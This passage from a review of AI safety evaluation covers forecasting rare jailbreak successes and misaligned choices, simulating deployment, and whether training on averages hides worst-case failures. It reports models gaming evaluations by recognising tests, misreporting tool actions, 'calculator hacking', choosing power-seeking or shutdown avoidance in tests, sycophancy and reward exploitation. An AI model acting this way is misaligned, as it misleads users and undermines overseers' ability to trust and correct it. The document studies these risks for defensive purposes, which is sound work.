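Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. One is the *worst-query risk*, the highest elicitation probability among n queries, which is 1.7% for 100,000 queries in this example. Another is the *behaviour frequency*, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To forecast it, we find the number of queries at which the line reaches that threshold. For a threshold of 10%, that number is about 2.6 million, so roughly one query in 2.6 million has an elicitation probability above 10%.

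If the line holds throughout the tail, the *aggregate risk* for 100,000 queries, or the chance that at least one of them produces a failure, is about 12%. This is much higher than the worst-query risk because many queries are only slightly less dangerous than the worst one. A developer who looked only for a single reliable jailbreak would overlook most of this risk.

### How accurate the forecasts were

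To test the method, Jones and colleagues needed far more queries than the forecasts would use. They had a non-refusing version of Claude write 100,000 queries for each of 19 chemical and biological topics, all meant to extract dangerous information. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against larger sets. In most tests they measured the probability that a model would write a specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate it without sampling answers.

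They compared their Gumbel-tail method with a simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the elicitation scores and calculates the highest score to expect. The log-normal forecast therefore depends mostly on typical queries, while the Gumbel-tail forecast depends only on the ten worst. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

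| | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Error in worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Error in behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Error in aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Typical queries were a poor guide to the worst ones. The log-normal method's forecasts of behaviour frequency were off by a factor of at least 2,000 on average, compared with about 6 or 7 for the Gumbel-tail method. The log-normal method also underestimated the worst-query risk far more often, which is the more dangerous error because it gives developers false confidence.

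The Gumbel-tail method is still imprecise. Its average error in worst-query risk corresponds to a factor of 50, although 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method did better with more data, and 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten when Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000.

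The probability of one exact sentence is also only a proxy for harm, since a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of them correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

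They also tested whether the method could forecast misaligned actions by a model that nobody was attacking. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, for assistants with various jobs and personalities. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. Forecasts are most needed for questions where no test prompt had raised the probability above 50%, and on those the average errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from its actions in a real task.

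A final experiment used the forecasts to plan red-teaming, in which people or programs search for queries that make a model fail. With a fixed budget, a red team might generate 50,000 queries with a cheap model or 5,000 with a better one. The forecasts identified the more productive option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was better more often. When one option uncovered more than 100 times as much risk as the other, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. This seems a sensible use of an imprecise forecast, because a mistake would waste some computation rather than lead to the release of an unsafe model.

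### Why the line can miss the worst queries

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the same method on real user prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They selected prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among another 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

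They trace such errors to several causes. Chance alone tends to make the forecasts too high, which may partly explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. A bend in the tail can make them too high or too low. The most troubling cause is a rare kind of query that is missing from the test set. If one query in 10,000 uses an unusual type of attack, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million queries will contain about 100. When the test misses these queries, its ten highest scores all come from other kinds of query, so a better way of fitting the line would not help.

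The proposed remedy is to train the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. Training repeatedly splits a large set of queries into a small test set and a larger simulated deployment, and adjusts the model to reduce the error in forecasting the deployment from the test set. In a game where a small model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, and the model also became much less likely to reveal them.

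An accurate forecast doesn't imply a safe model. In a version without a rule against raising the risk scores during training, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method also needs a large sample of dangerous queries for training, so it can't protect against kinds of attack missing from that sample.

### Replaying real conversations

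In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take a random sample of users' past conversations with OpenAI's current model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next answer. A separate model then grades the new answers for each kind of misbehaviour. If 20 of 100,000 answers contain harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. After the release, the researchers grade real conversations with the new model the same way and compare the results.

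The main test in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, from producing hateful content to falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release. They also made forecasts for earlier models in hindsight, and used about 1.3 million conversations in total. The median error was a factor of 1.5.

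One of the best forecasts was of how often the model would misstate what its tools had done. The previous model did this in 65 of every 100,000 answers. The simulation predicted a rate of 198 for the new model, and the real rate after release was 207. One of the worst forecasts was of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it were searching. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a much more accurate forecast.

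Simulation gave a better estimate than that simple assumption for only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. However, it did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Developers most need a forecast in such cases, when a new model behaves differently from the last one.

Simulation was also better than OpenAI's usual benchmark of difficult prompts at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Across three releases, both methods made predictions in 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Simulation got the direction right in 12 and the benchmark in seven. The sample is small, but it supports the view that scores on difficult prompts poorly predict the rates users will encounter.

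Realistic conversations also help because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it recognised nearly all the traditional ones, but it classified only about 5% of the real conversations as tests, and about the same share of the simulated ones. The testing organisation Apollo, quoted in the newsletter Transformer, said that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment because it so often recognised that it was being tested.

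The main weakness of simulation is that it can miss rare failures. OpenAI says simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure just below that limit would happen nearly 5,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, as in importance sampling, but this works only if some of the old conversations provoke the failure.

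A new kind of misbehaviour has to be even more common before researchers can expect to notice it. For GPT-5.4, the audit could rule out only new kinds that appeared in more than about 1 in 35,000 answers, and that assumes it would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. Graders may also miss deception if they can't follow the model's reasoning. This could become a bigger problem, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

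### Measuring rare behaviour from outside

Outside testers usually can't see the developer's conversations or the model's internal workings. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) therefore creates its own distribution of prompts. Its method, RARETRAP, draws 200 random numbers from a standard bell curve. A fixed formula turns these into 40 points in the embedding space of a small open model, where each token has its own position. RARETRAP then replaces each point with the nearest token and joins the 40 tokens into a prompt.

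Every prompt comes from the same random process, so each has a definite probability. This lets testers estimate the *exceedance probability*, the chance that a random prompt produces an answer at least as bad as some threshold. Testers only need to send prompts to the target model and read its answers, so the method works on commercial models.

To reach rare outcomes, RARETRAP uses subset simulation, which, like the method of Parulekar and Liu, works through a series of more common events. Eshra and colleagues used it to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, on its high reasoning setting, would generate at least 20,000 tokens in response to a random prompt:

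1. They sent the model 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens.
2. They kept the 100 prompts behind those answers and made small random changes to the numbers that had generated them. They accepted a change only if the new answer also had at least 878 tokens, and continued until they had a new set of 1,000. The longest tenth now had at least 1,719 tokens.
3. They repeated the process from that level, which raised the cut-off to 8,118 tokens. In the next set of 1,000, about 335 answers reached 20,000 tokens.

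Each of the three cut-offs kept one tenth of the set, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 prompts. The same number of purely random prompts would have produced about one such answer on average, too few for a useful estimate.

Eshra and colleagues also compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four cases where the event was common enough to check, and the average estimates agreed. They don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer events. They tested only excessively long and repetitive answers, which waste computing power but rarely endanger anyone. To apply RARETRAP to dangerous advice, testers would need a severity score that rises gradually, as they would with the method of Dorman and colleagues.

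The choice of prompt distribution also greatly affects the estimate. For one Nvidia model, the estimated chance of an answer with at least 20,000 tokens was 55% when the prompts came from the model's own embedding space and 0.9% when they came from another model's. Nothing in the procedure makes the prompts resemble real requests, so neither number is the rate that users would see. Eshra and colleagues present the results as reference measures for comparing models on the same prompts.

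### When future queries differ from past ones

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and future queries come from the same distribution, and deployment simulation depends on future conversations resembling recent ones. RARETRAP's own estimates don't need this kind of assumption, but using them to predict harm in deployment requires an even stronger one.

Moderate changes in how people use AI may not much affect forecasts of common misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI notes in an accompanying post that people's use of AI has changed considerably since then, but the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 with recent conversations to 2.44 with the old ones. The old conversations were less useful for comparing two models, and forecasts based on them correctly identified which would behave better only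 64% of the time.

Rare failures are much more sensitive to such changes. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard overall measures and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment. Suppose that after release, one query in a million uses a new attack that always works. A comparison of old and new queries would probably miss such a small change, but a billion queries would include 1,000 successful attacks.

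Attackers can cause this kind of change by repeating and sharing the queries that work best. In the worked example, trying the worst of 100,000 queries 42 times would give a better than even chance of success. Attackers can also modify a promising query until it works, whereas Jones and colleagues study attackers who don't adapt. They acknowledge that real attackers may adapt, and leave the effect on their forecasts for later research.

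Old conversations can't show what a model will do in a new use, such as when a developer gives it access to people's bank accounts. Oversampling them won't reveal any new kind of rare failure that this access creates. Williams and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence that the forecasts would hold after a sudden change in what a model can do.

Long tasks by AI agents (models that take many actions with little supervision) are even harder to forecast, because the agent's own actions affect what it encounters next. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop. A new model that edits a file differently will get different error messages, so the situations recorded with the old model may never arise. Testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

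Williams and colleagues tried to solve this for coding by having another model imitate the tools. They replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, and gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge shown a real and an imitated session mistook the imitation for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitator didn't have this extra information, the judge made that mistake only 11.6% of the time.

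This is promising for single requests, even those that involve hundreds of actions, but it doesn't establish what an agent will do after running for weeks alongside other agents and accumulating its own notes. *Emergence World* (2026) argues that developers can't confidently apply the results of short tests to such agents until researchers have measured how behaviour changes over time.

Developers can reduce some of these problems by continuing to measure after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and refitting the line as new queries arrive. The forecast would reflect gradual changes in use and might give warning before the first serious failure. It would help less against an attack that works the first time someone tries it.

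### What forecasts and red-teaming can support

Red-teaming doesn't depend on past traffic, because testers search for failures directly. But as Eshra and colleagues explain, the search concentrates on prompts that cause failures, so it can't show how common failures are. If a red team breaks a model with 20 of 10,000 prompts, the 0.2% rate reflects the team's methods and is almost no help in estimating how often ordinary users would cause failures.

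Jones and colleagues add that a search may find a failure too rare to ever come up in practice, or miss a common one by trying the wrong kind of prompt. Rarity is reassuring if a bizarre string of characters makes a model give bad medical advice, since patients would never type it, but not if the string makes the model help with a weapon.

The two approaches therefore suit different release decisions. When a failure is frequent but does modest harm, the developer mainly needs to know its rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used deployment simulation to forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, or about 200,000 more such answers per billion. OpenAI judged that the model still met its safety standard. People may disagree about whether the increase is acceptable, but the forecast gives them a number to discuss, which red-teaming could not have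 supplied.

One jailbreak that reliably gets a model to help with weapons or serious cyberattacks can be reason enough to delay a release or add safeguards, however rare it was in past conversations. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours (computing time on specialised AI chips) to search automatically for jailbreaks that worked across many requests, alongside tests by human experts. Finding a jailbreak proves that a weakness exists and gives the developer an example to fix, but finding none is weaker evidence that the model is safe, since real attackers may search harder.

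A Gumbel-tail forecast can help when testers have found no failure but some queries have come close. In the worked example, the line reaches a 45% chance of success at a billion queries, although the worst query observed had only a 1 in 10,000 chance. That forecast would justify more testing or stronger safeguards, but a low forecast is much weaker grounds for release. Jones and colleagues checked their method over at most three orders of magnitude, and even over that range a third of their worst-query forecasts were too low. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion requires extrapolating over six.

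Unlike red-teaming, forecasting lets a developer publish a number before release that anyone can later compare with what happened. This has only partly worked so far. In the GPT-5.6 report, OpenAI said it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. It promised to make such checks possible in future reports. Without these checks, outsiders can't tell how much margin for error a forecast needs.

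## Whether optimising for typical performance hides worst-case failures

A developer who can't forecast a rare failure may still hope that it will disappear as the model improves. Developers mostly improve models by raising average scores, and critics of this practice make three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that an average doesn't show how bad the rare worst cases, or the tail, are. The second is that choosing between models by their averages tends to favour models with bad tails. The third is that training a model to do well on average causes tail failures it wouldn't otherwise have.

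### How far averages and tails differ in practice

As a matter of arithmetic, an average can hide rare, severe failures, but how often this happens in real models is a separate question.

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, put 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects to eleven well-known models. Three language models then rated each answer from 0 to 1 for bias (B), unfairness (F), ethical problems (E) and factual unreliability (K), without knowing which model had written it. The researchers combined the four ratings into a single log-risk:

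L = −log[(1 − B)(1 − F)(1 − E)(1 − K)]

For example, an answer rated 0.5 for bias, 0.5 for unfairness and 0 for the rest has a log-risk of 1.39. They compared each model's average log-risk with its CVaR over the worst 5% of prompts (about 45). The table shows six of the eleven models.

| Model | Average log-risk | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 |
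| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.74 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.99 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 |

Abhishek and colleagues say that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail risk, but their results for the eleven models contain no such pair. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have nearly equal averages, and their tail scores differ by only 8%. Ranking all eleven models by CVaR instead of average risk swaps only these two. The model with the lowest average risk also has the lowest tail risk.

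The average was less reliable for measuring improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average log-risk was 93% lower than Llama 3.1 405B's, but its CVaR was only 80% lower. These percentages describe the judges' scores, not real harm. A model could also lower its score by refusing to answer, and two of the judges rated their own answers as well as other models'. Most importantly, prompts in the worst 5% are still fairly common, so the close match between averages and tails may not hold for much rarer failures.

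Simulated robots provide clearer examples of a good average with a bad tail. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, studied programs that learn to steer a robot past hazards or to make it run without exceeding a speed limit. Each violation adds to a trial's penalty, and the average penalty must not exceed 25. Because a program can meet this limit despite a few trials with very high penalties, they also calculated the average penalty of the worst 10% of trials, and called a program tail-safe only if that was within 25 too.

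In the main comparisons on navigation, only three combinations of task and training method met the limit on average cost. Their average costs were 19, 20 and 8, but the costs in their worst tenths averaged 139, 204 and 76. All three also earned little or no task reward. The other combinations exceeded the limit even on average, so the average alone would have shown that they were unsafe.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the tail within the limit on one navigation task, using four kinds of stricter training:

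- predicting which states would lead to a violation, and avoiding them
- telling the program how much of its cost budget was left
- setting the penalty according to the costs of the ten most recent training runs
- predicting the whole distribution of future costs, and penalising its upper end

None of these methods worked. As the penalties increased, the robots earned almost no reward, while the average cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130. Two of them failed in the same way on a second navigation task.

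The speed-limit tasks were much easier. One method kept the tail within the limit in every training run on three of the four tasks. A version that penalised only average cost also did so on both tasks where the researchers tried it. Standard methods could also produce a tail-safe program when trained to an average cost of 5 or 10 instead of 25, but the researchers did only one training run per setting.

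Whether a limit on average cost also controls the worst runs seems to depend on whether a robot can be safe and successful at the same time. Runs that were both were common on the speed-limit tasks but rare or absent on the navigation tasks, perhaps because the hazards lay where the robot had to go. A high number of safe runs did not guarantee that the worst runs were close to the limit. In one navigation test, 94 of 100 runs were within the limit, but the worst ten still had an average cost of 116. The figures don't transfer to chat models, but they show that a limit on the average sometimes controls the worst cases and sometimes leaves them several times over the limit.

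### Whether choosing by averages favours bad tails

Suppose a developer picks the model with the highest average score from ten candidates, and that average scores and tail risk both follow bell curves with correlation r. The chosen model's tail risk will then average 1.54r standard deviations above a typical candidate's. Choosing by average score therefore has no effect on tail risk if the correlation is zero, and reduces it if the correlation is negative, as the SHARP results roughly suggest. Repeated sampling reversed the ranking of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which shows that choosing by average score can go wrong but not that it usually does.

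A model's score and the harm it causes can rise together if the same trait increases both. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update with this problem. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

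The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Before the release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including those of the model's behaviour. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use with those of other users. These aggregate measures suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had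 no release test for it. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive measurements, and it released the update.

The release was complete on 25 April, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In it, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

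OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user metrics look good. For some updates, it plans an extra trial with users who volunteer to give feedback.

OpenAI's sycophantic update is good evidence that choosing a model by user approval can favour a harmful trait. It is much weaker evidence about rare failures, because the update changed the model's ordinary answers. OpenAI had measured whether people liked the answers but not whether the answers were sycophantic, and an average sycophancy score might well have revealed the problem. The worst effects were probably in a small number of conversations, such as those with people in a mental health crisis, but OpenAI's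 account doesn't include the number of people harmed.

### How training on an average could cause failures

The strongest theoretical argument that training can cause such failures concerns errors in the reward. In RLHF, the reward model (the one that predicts people's preferences) gives each answer a score, which we can write as

U = V + X

where V is the answer's true value and X is the reward model's error. Developers try to limit the effect of errors by keeping the trained model close to the base model it started from. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

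KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log[P(y)/Q(y)]

Here P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the base model give answer y. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as the trained model becomes more likely to give answers that the base model rarely gives. Training maximises the average of U, minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

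Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty on divergence from the base model can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. In that case, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily little divergence. If the true value of answers is light-tailed, the average true value of such a model's answers approaches a level no higher than the base model's as the divergence goes to zero.

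The proof constructs a model that behaves almost exactly like the base model but occasionally gives an answer with an enormous error in its score. Suppose the base model's errors follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2, so that an error exceeds t with probability 1/t². The table shows what happens if training makes the answers with enormous errors more common.

| Error above | Chance under the base model | Chance after training | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
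|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.082 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.020 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10,000 | 200,000 | 0.003 |

From each row to the next, the overrated answers become rarer, the reward rises and the divergence shrinks. By the last row, the model's average reward has risen by 200,000, entirely from error, while 9,999 of every 10,000 answers are as likely to be good or bad as before.

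The penalty is far more effective when errors are light-tailed. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), raising the average reward by 20 would require a divergence of at least 17, about 200 times as much as in the first row. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the average true value rise without limit.

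The tail of the errors also matters when a developer selects answers by score. Suppose the developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold and repeatedly raises it, and that the errors in the scores are independent of the answers' true value. If the errors have a sufficiently heavy tail, the average true value of the remaining answers falls back to the average before selection, but if the tail is light enough, it rises without limit.

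Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They give an example in which the true value follows a standard bell curve and the reward model makes errors only on mediocre answers, those with a true value between −1 and 1. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores still go almost entirely to mediocre answers. As the threshold rises, the average true value approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among mediocre answers, those near 1 are the likeliest to pass a high threshold.)

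### What the theorem implies for real models

The theorem proves that such a model exists but doesn't show that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow, which might allow the true value to grow too. They expect more trouble when developers hold the divergence at a fixed level, as is common, because the model may then gain more reward by giving worse ordinary answers. The theorem also doesn't imply that the overrated answers are dangerous, since they could be gibberish that the reward model scores highly.

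To see whether real errors are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores mostly followed a rough bell curve, which suggests light-tailed errors, but the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

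They also used an automated search to find text that the larger reward model would score very highly. If a chat model produced the highest-scoring text 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, at a divergence of 13.35. The reward was small and the text was extremely improbable, which is the opposite of what the theorem requires.

These results make the failure less likely in those two reward models but don't rule it out. A heavy tail that began with answers rarer than about 1 in 30,000 would probably not appear in the samples, and the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Light tails also don't guarantee success. Kwa and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which small reward models led to worse answers when researchers optimised against them too hard, and suspect that the errors and the true value were not independent.

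Developers could prevent the failure in the theorem by capping the reward, but capping a score that measures harm would be dangerous. If the highest possible penalty were 10, a recipe for a nerve agent would receive the same penalty as any other answer that reached 10. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* describes another option, which is to limit how much more likely any answer can become. If no answer could become more than ten times as likely, the overrated answers in the first row of the table would rise from 1 in a million to at most 1 in 100,000, and the gain in average reward would fall from 20 to about 0.02.

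### Training on the worst answers

Other researchers have changed the training goal itself. Safe RLHF limits average cost, as an earlier section explained, and its high-confidence version, HC-RLHF, requires strong evidence that the model meets the limit:

P(average cost ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here τ is the limit and δ is the accepted chance of error, such as 5%. This protects against an estimated average that meets the limit only by chance but, like Safe RLHF, doesn't constrain the tail.

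Risk-averse RLHF, which Chaudhary and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the average with CVaR:

maximise the average over prompts x of CVaR_α[G(x, y)]

G is the reward for answer y minus the penalty for moving away from the original model, and α is the fraction of worst answers to each prompt that training should improve. An α of 0.1 means the worst 10%, while an α of 1 gives ordinary RLHF. In practice, the method samples answers, ranks them by reward and trains on the lowest-ranked ones.

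Each value of α requires a separately trained model. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained one model that takes α as an input along with the prompt. A small added network uses α to decide how to mix five sets of adjustments to the model's parameters. Their method relies on another way of writing CVaR:

CVaR_α(G) = the maximum over η of [η − (1/α) × the average of max(η − G, 0)]

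The cut-off η separates the worst answers from the rest. Suppose ten answers have rewards from 1 to 10 and α is 0.2. With η at 2, only the answer with reward 1 falls below the cut-off, and the formula gives 2 − 5 × 0.1 = 1.5, the average of the two worst rewards. Training adjusts the model and the cut-off together, so it doesn't need to rank the answers.

Liu and colleagues also trained separate risk-averse models for comparison. The table shows results for Pythia-70M, a very small model, on three tasks: giving harmless answers, continuing texts without toxic language, and writing positive film reviews. Higher scores are better, and the scales differ between tasks.

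| Task and answers measured | Before training | Trained on the worst 90% | Trained on the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, worst 20% | −2.83 | 5.57 | 8.48 |
| Harmlessness, worst 80% | −2.38 | 8.74 | 9.14 |
| Toxicity, worst 20% | −0.460 | −0.292 | −0.105 |
| Toxicity, worst 80% | −0.400 | −0.094 | −0.086 |
| Film reviews, worst 20% | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews, worst 80% | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

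Training on the worst 10% of answers gave much better results in the tail than training on the worst 90%, which is close to ordinary training. For film reviews, the near-average score fell from 0.89 to 0.79, but that difference is well within the variation between training runs. The near-average score didn't drop on the other two tasks, but their scores measure only harm. A model could score well with useless answers, so the table can't show how much helpfulness was lost in making the tail safer.

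The single adjustable model did almost as well as separate ones. It scored 8.54 on the worst 20% of harmlessness answers, a level it had not trained on, while a model trained for that level scored 8.58. It needed about 1% more parameters and 8% more training time than one ordinary risk-averse model. Liu and colleagues don't solve the problem of choosing α, and they warn that someone could deliberately choose a less cautious setting. For high-stakes uses, they recommend restricting users to a tested range.

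### Comparing whole distributions of harm

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, use stochastic dominance, which compares whole distributions instead of a single average. A new model dominates an old one in safety if its cost is no higher at any quantile. Its median answer must be at least as harmless as the old model's median answer, its 99th percentile must be at least as harmless as the old 99th percentile, and so on. Their method, RAD, maximises reward subject to

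∫ w(q) × max(Q_old(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

where Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, from 0 to 1, and κ is the required improvement. The weights w(q) let developers choose which part of the distribution matters most. Putting all the weight on the highest costs gives a version based on CVaR.

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and used a separate cost model to judge whether its answers were safe. Qwen answered 55% of the test prompts safely before safety training, 93% after Safe RLHF and 97% after the CVaR version of RAD. For RAD with equal weights on the quantiles, the share was 92%, and with nearly all the weight near a single quantile it was 88%, although both figures varied considerably between training runs.

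The CVaR version reduced the tail cost more than Safe RLHF did, but reduced the average cost about 9% less. It also lost more often to Safe RLHF when a reward model compared the helpfulness of their answers. Three other versions gave safe answers 96% of the time and were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training, another language model judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%. That difference is too small to be convincing, given how much the results varied between runs.

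RAD's constraint is also weaker than true dominance because it counts improvements but ignores quantiles where the new model is worse. Suppose every answer from the old model has a cost of 0 and κ is 10. A new model with a cost of −20 on 99% of its answers and 1,000 on the other 1% scores 19.8 with equal weights, so it satisfies the constraint despite a far worse tail. Its average cost is −9.8, so the equivalent limit in Safe RLHF, an average of −10 or less, would reject it. Chittepu and colleagues say that the ignored part usually shrinks towards zero during training, but the constraint doesn't require this.

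### Queries too rare for the worst 5%

One objection to all these methods is that CVaR at 5% still averages over events far more common than a one-in-a-million query. Such a query makes up only one in 50,000 of the worst 5% of queries. If the other answers in that group have an average harm of 10, the rare answer would need a harm of 500,000 to add as much to CVaR as all of them together. CVaR at 5% gives the rare query 20 times the weight it has in an ordinary average, which is a small improvement. The lowest α that Liu and colleagues used in training was 10%.

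Risk-averse RLHF is even less suited to rare queries, because it takes the worst answers to each prompt and then averages over prompts. If one prompt in a million always gets a harmful answer, its weight in that average is one in a million whatever α is. A lower α helps only when harmful answers to a given prompt are rare, as when a model usually refuses a common request but occasionally complies.

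RAD pools the answers to all prompts, so its weights could in principle concentrate on the worst one in a million answers. But developers would need to collect about 100 million answers to get 100 of these. Liu and colleagues' formula also struggles with rare answers. It multiplies the effect of each answer below the cut-off by 1/α, so with α at one in a million, most batches would contain no answers below the cut-off and a few would change the model drastically.

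A more practical solution is to change the set of prompts. If one real query in 10,000 is dangerous and a developer trains only on dangerous ones, the worst 5% of the training set corresponds to 1 in 200,000 real queries. The experiments with RAD did something similar. The untrained model gave unsafe answers to 45% of the test prompts, which must therefore have been much riskier than ordinary traffic. The objection is therefore strong against CVaR measured on ordinary queries but weaker when CVaR is measured on a well-chosen set of dangerous ones. Neither version helps with a kind of dangerous query that nobody thought to include.

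### Whether the effect is systematic

In the results from Liu and colleagues, training for typical performance mostly improved the tails rather than making them worse. Training on the worst 90% of answers improved the harmlessness tail about 74% as much as training on the worst 10% did, and the toxicity tail about 47% as much. The figures for RAD imply that Safe RLHF, which limits only the average, improved the tail about 60% as much as the CVaR version did.

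The film reviews are an exception. Training on the worst 90% of answers raised the near-average score from 0.57 to 0.89 but lowered the score for the worst 20% from 0.52 to 0.29. The strongest critics of average-based training predict this pattern, but the result comes from five training runs of a very small model and could be due to chance.

The word "systematically" is therefore justified for what averages leave out, because an average doesn't show how bad the worst cases are. The evidence is too thin to justify it for the claims about selection and training, which rest mainly on one well-documented release, a theorem about what is possible and a few experiments with mixed results. But those experiments measured fairly common failures. Training on the average will probably leave much rarer failures in place, even if it didn't cause them, because removing a harm of 1,000 that occurs in one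 answer in a million improves the average by 0.001, the same as removing a harm of 1 that occurs in one answer in a thousand.

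## Spending safety computation only on suspicious queries

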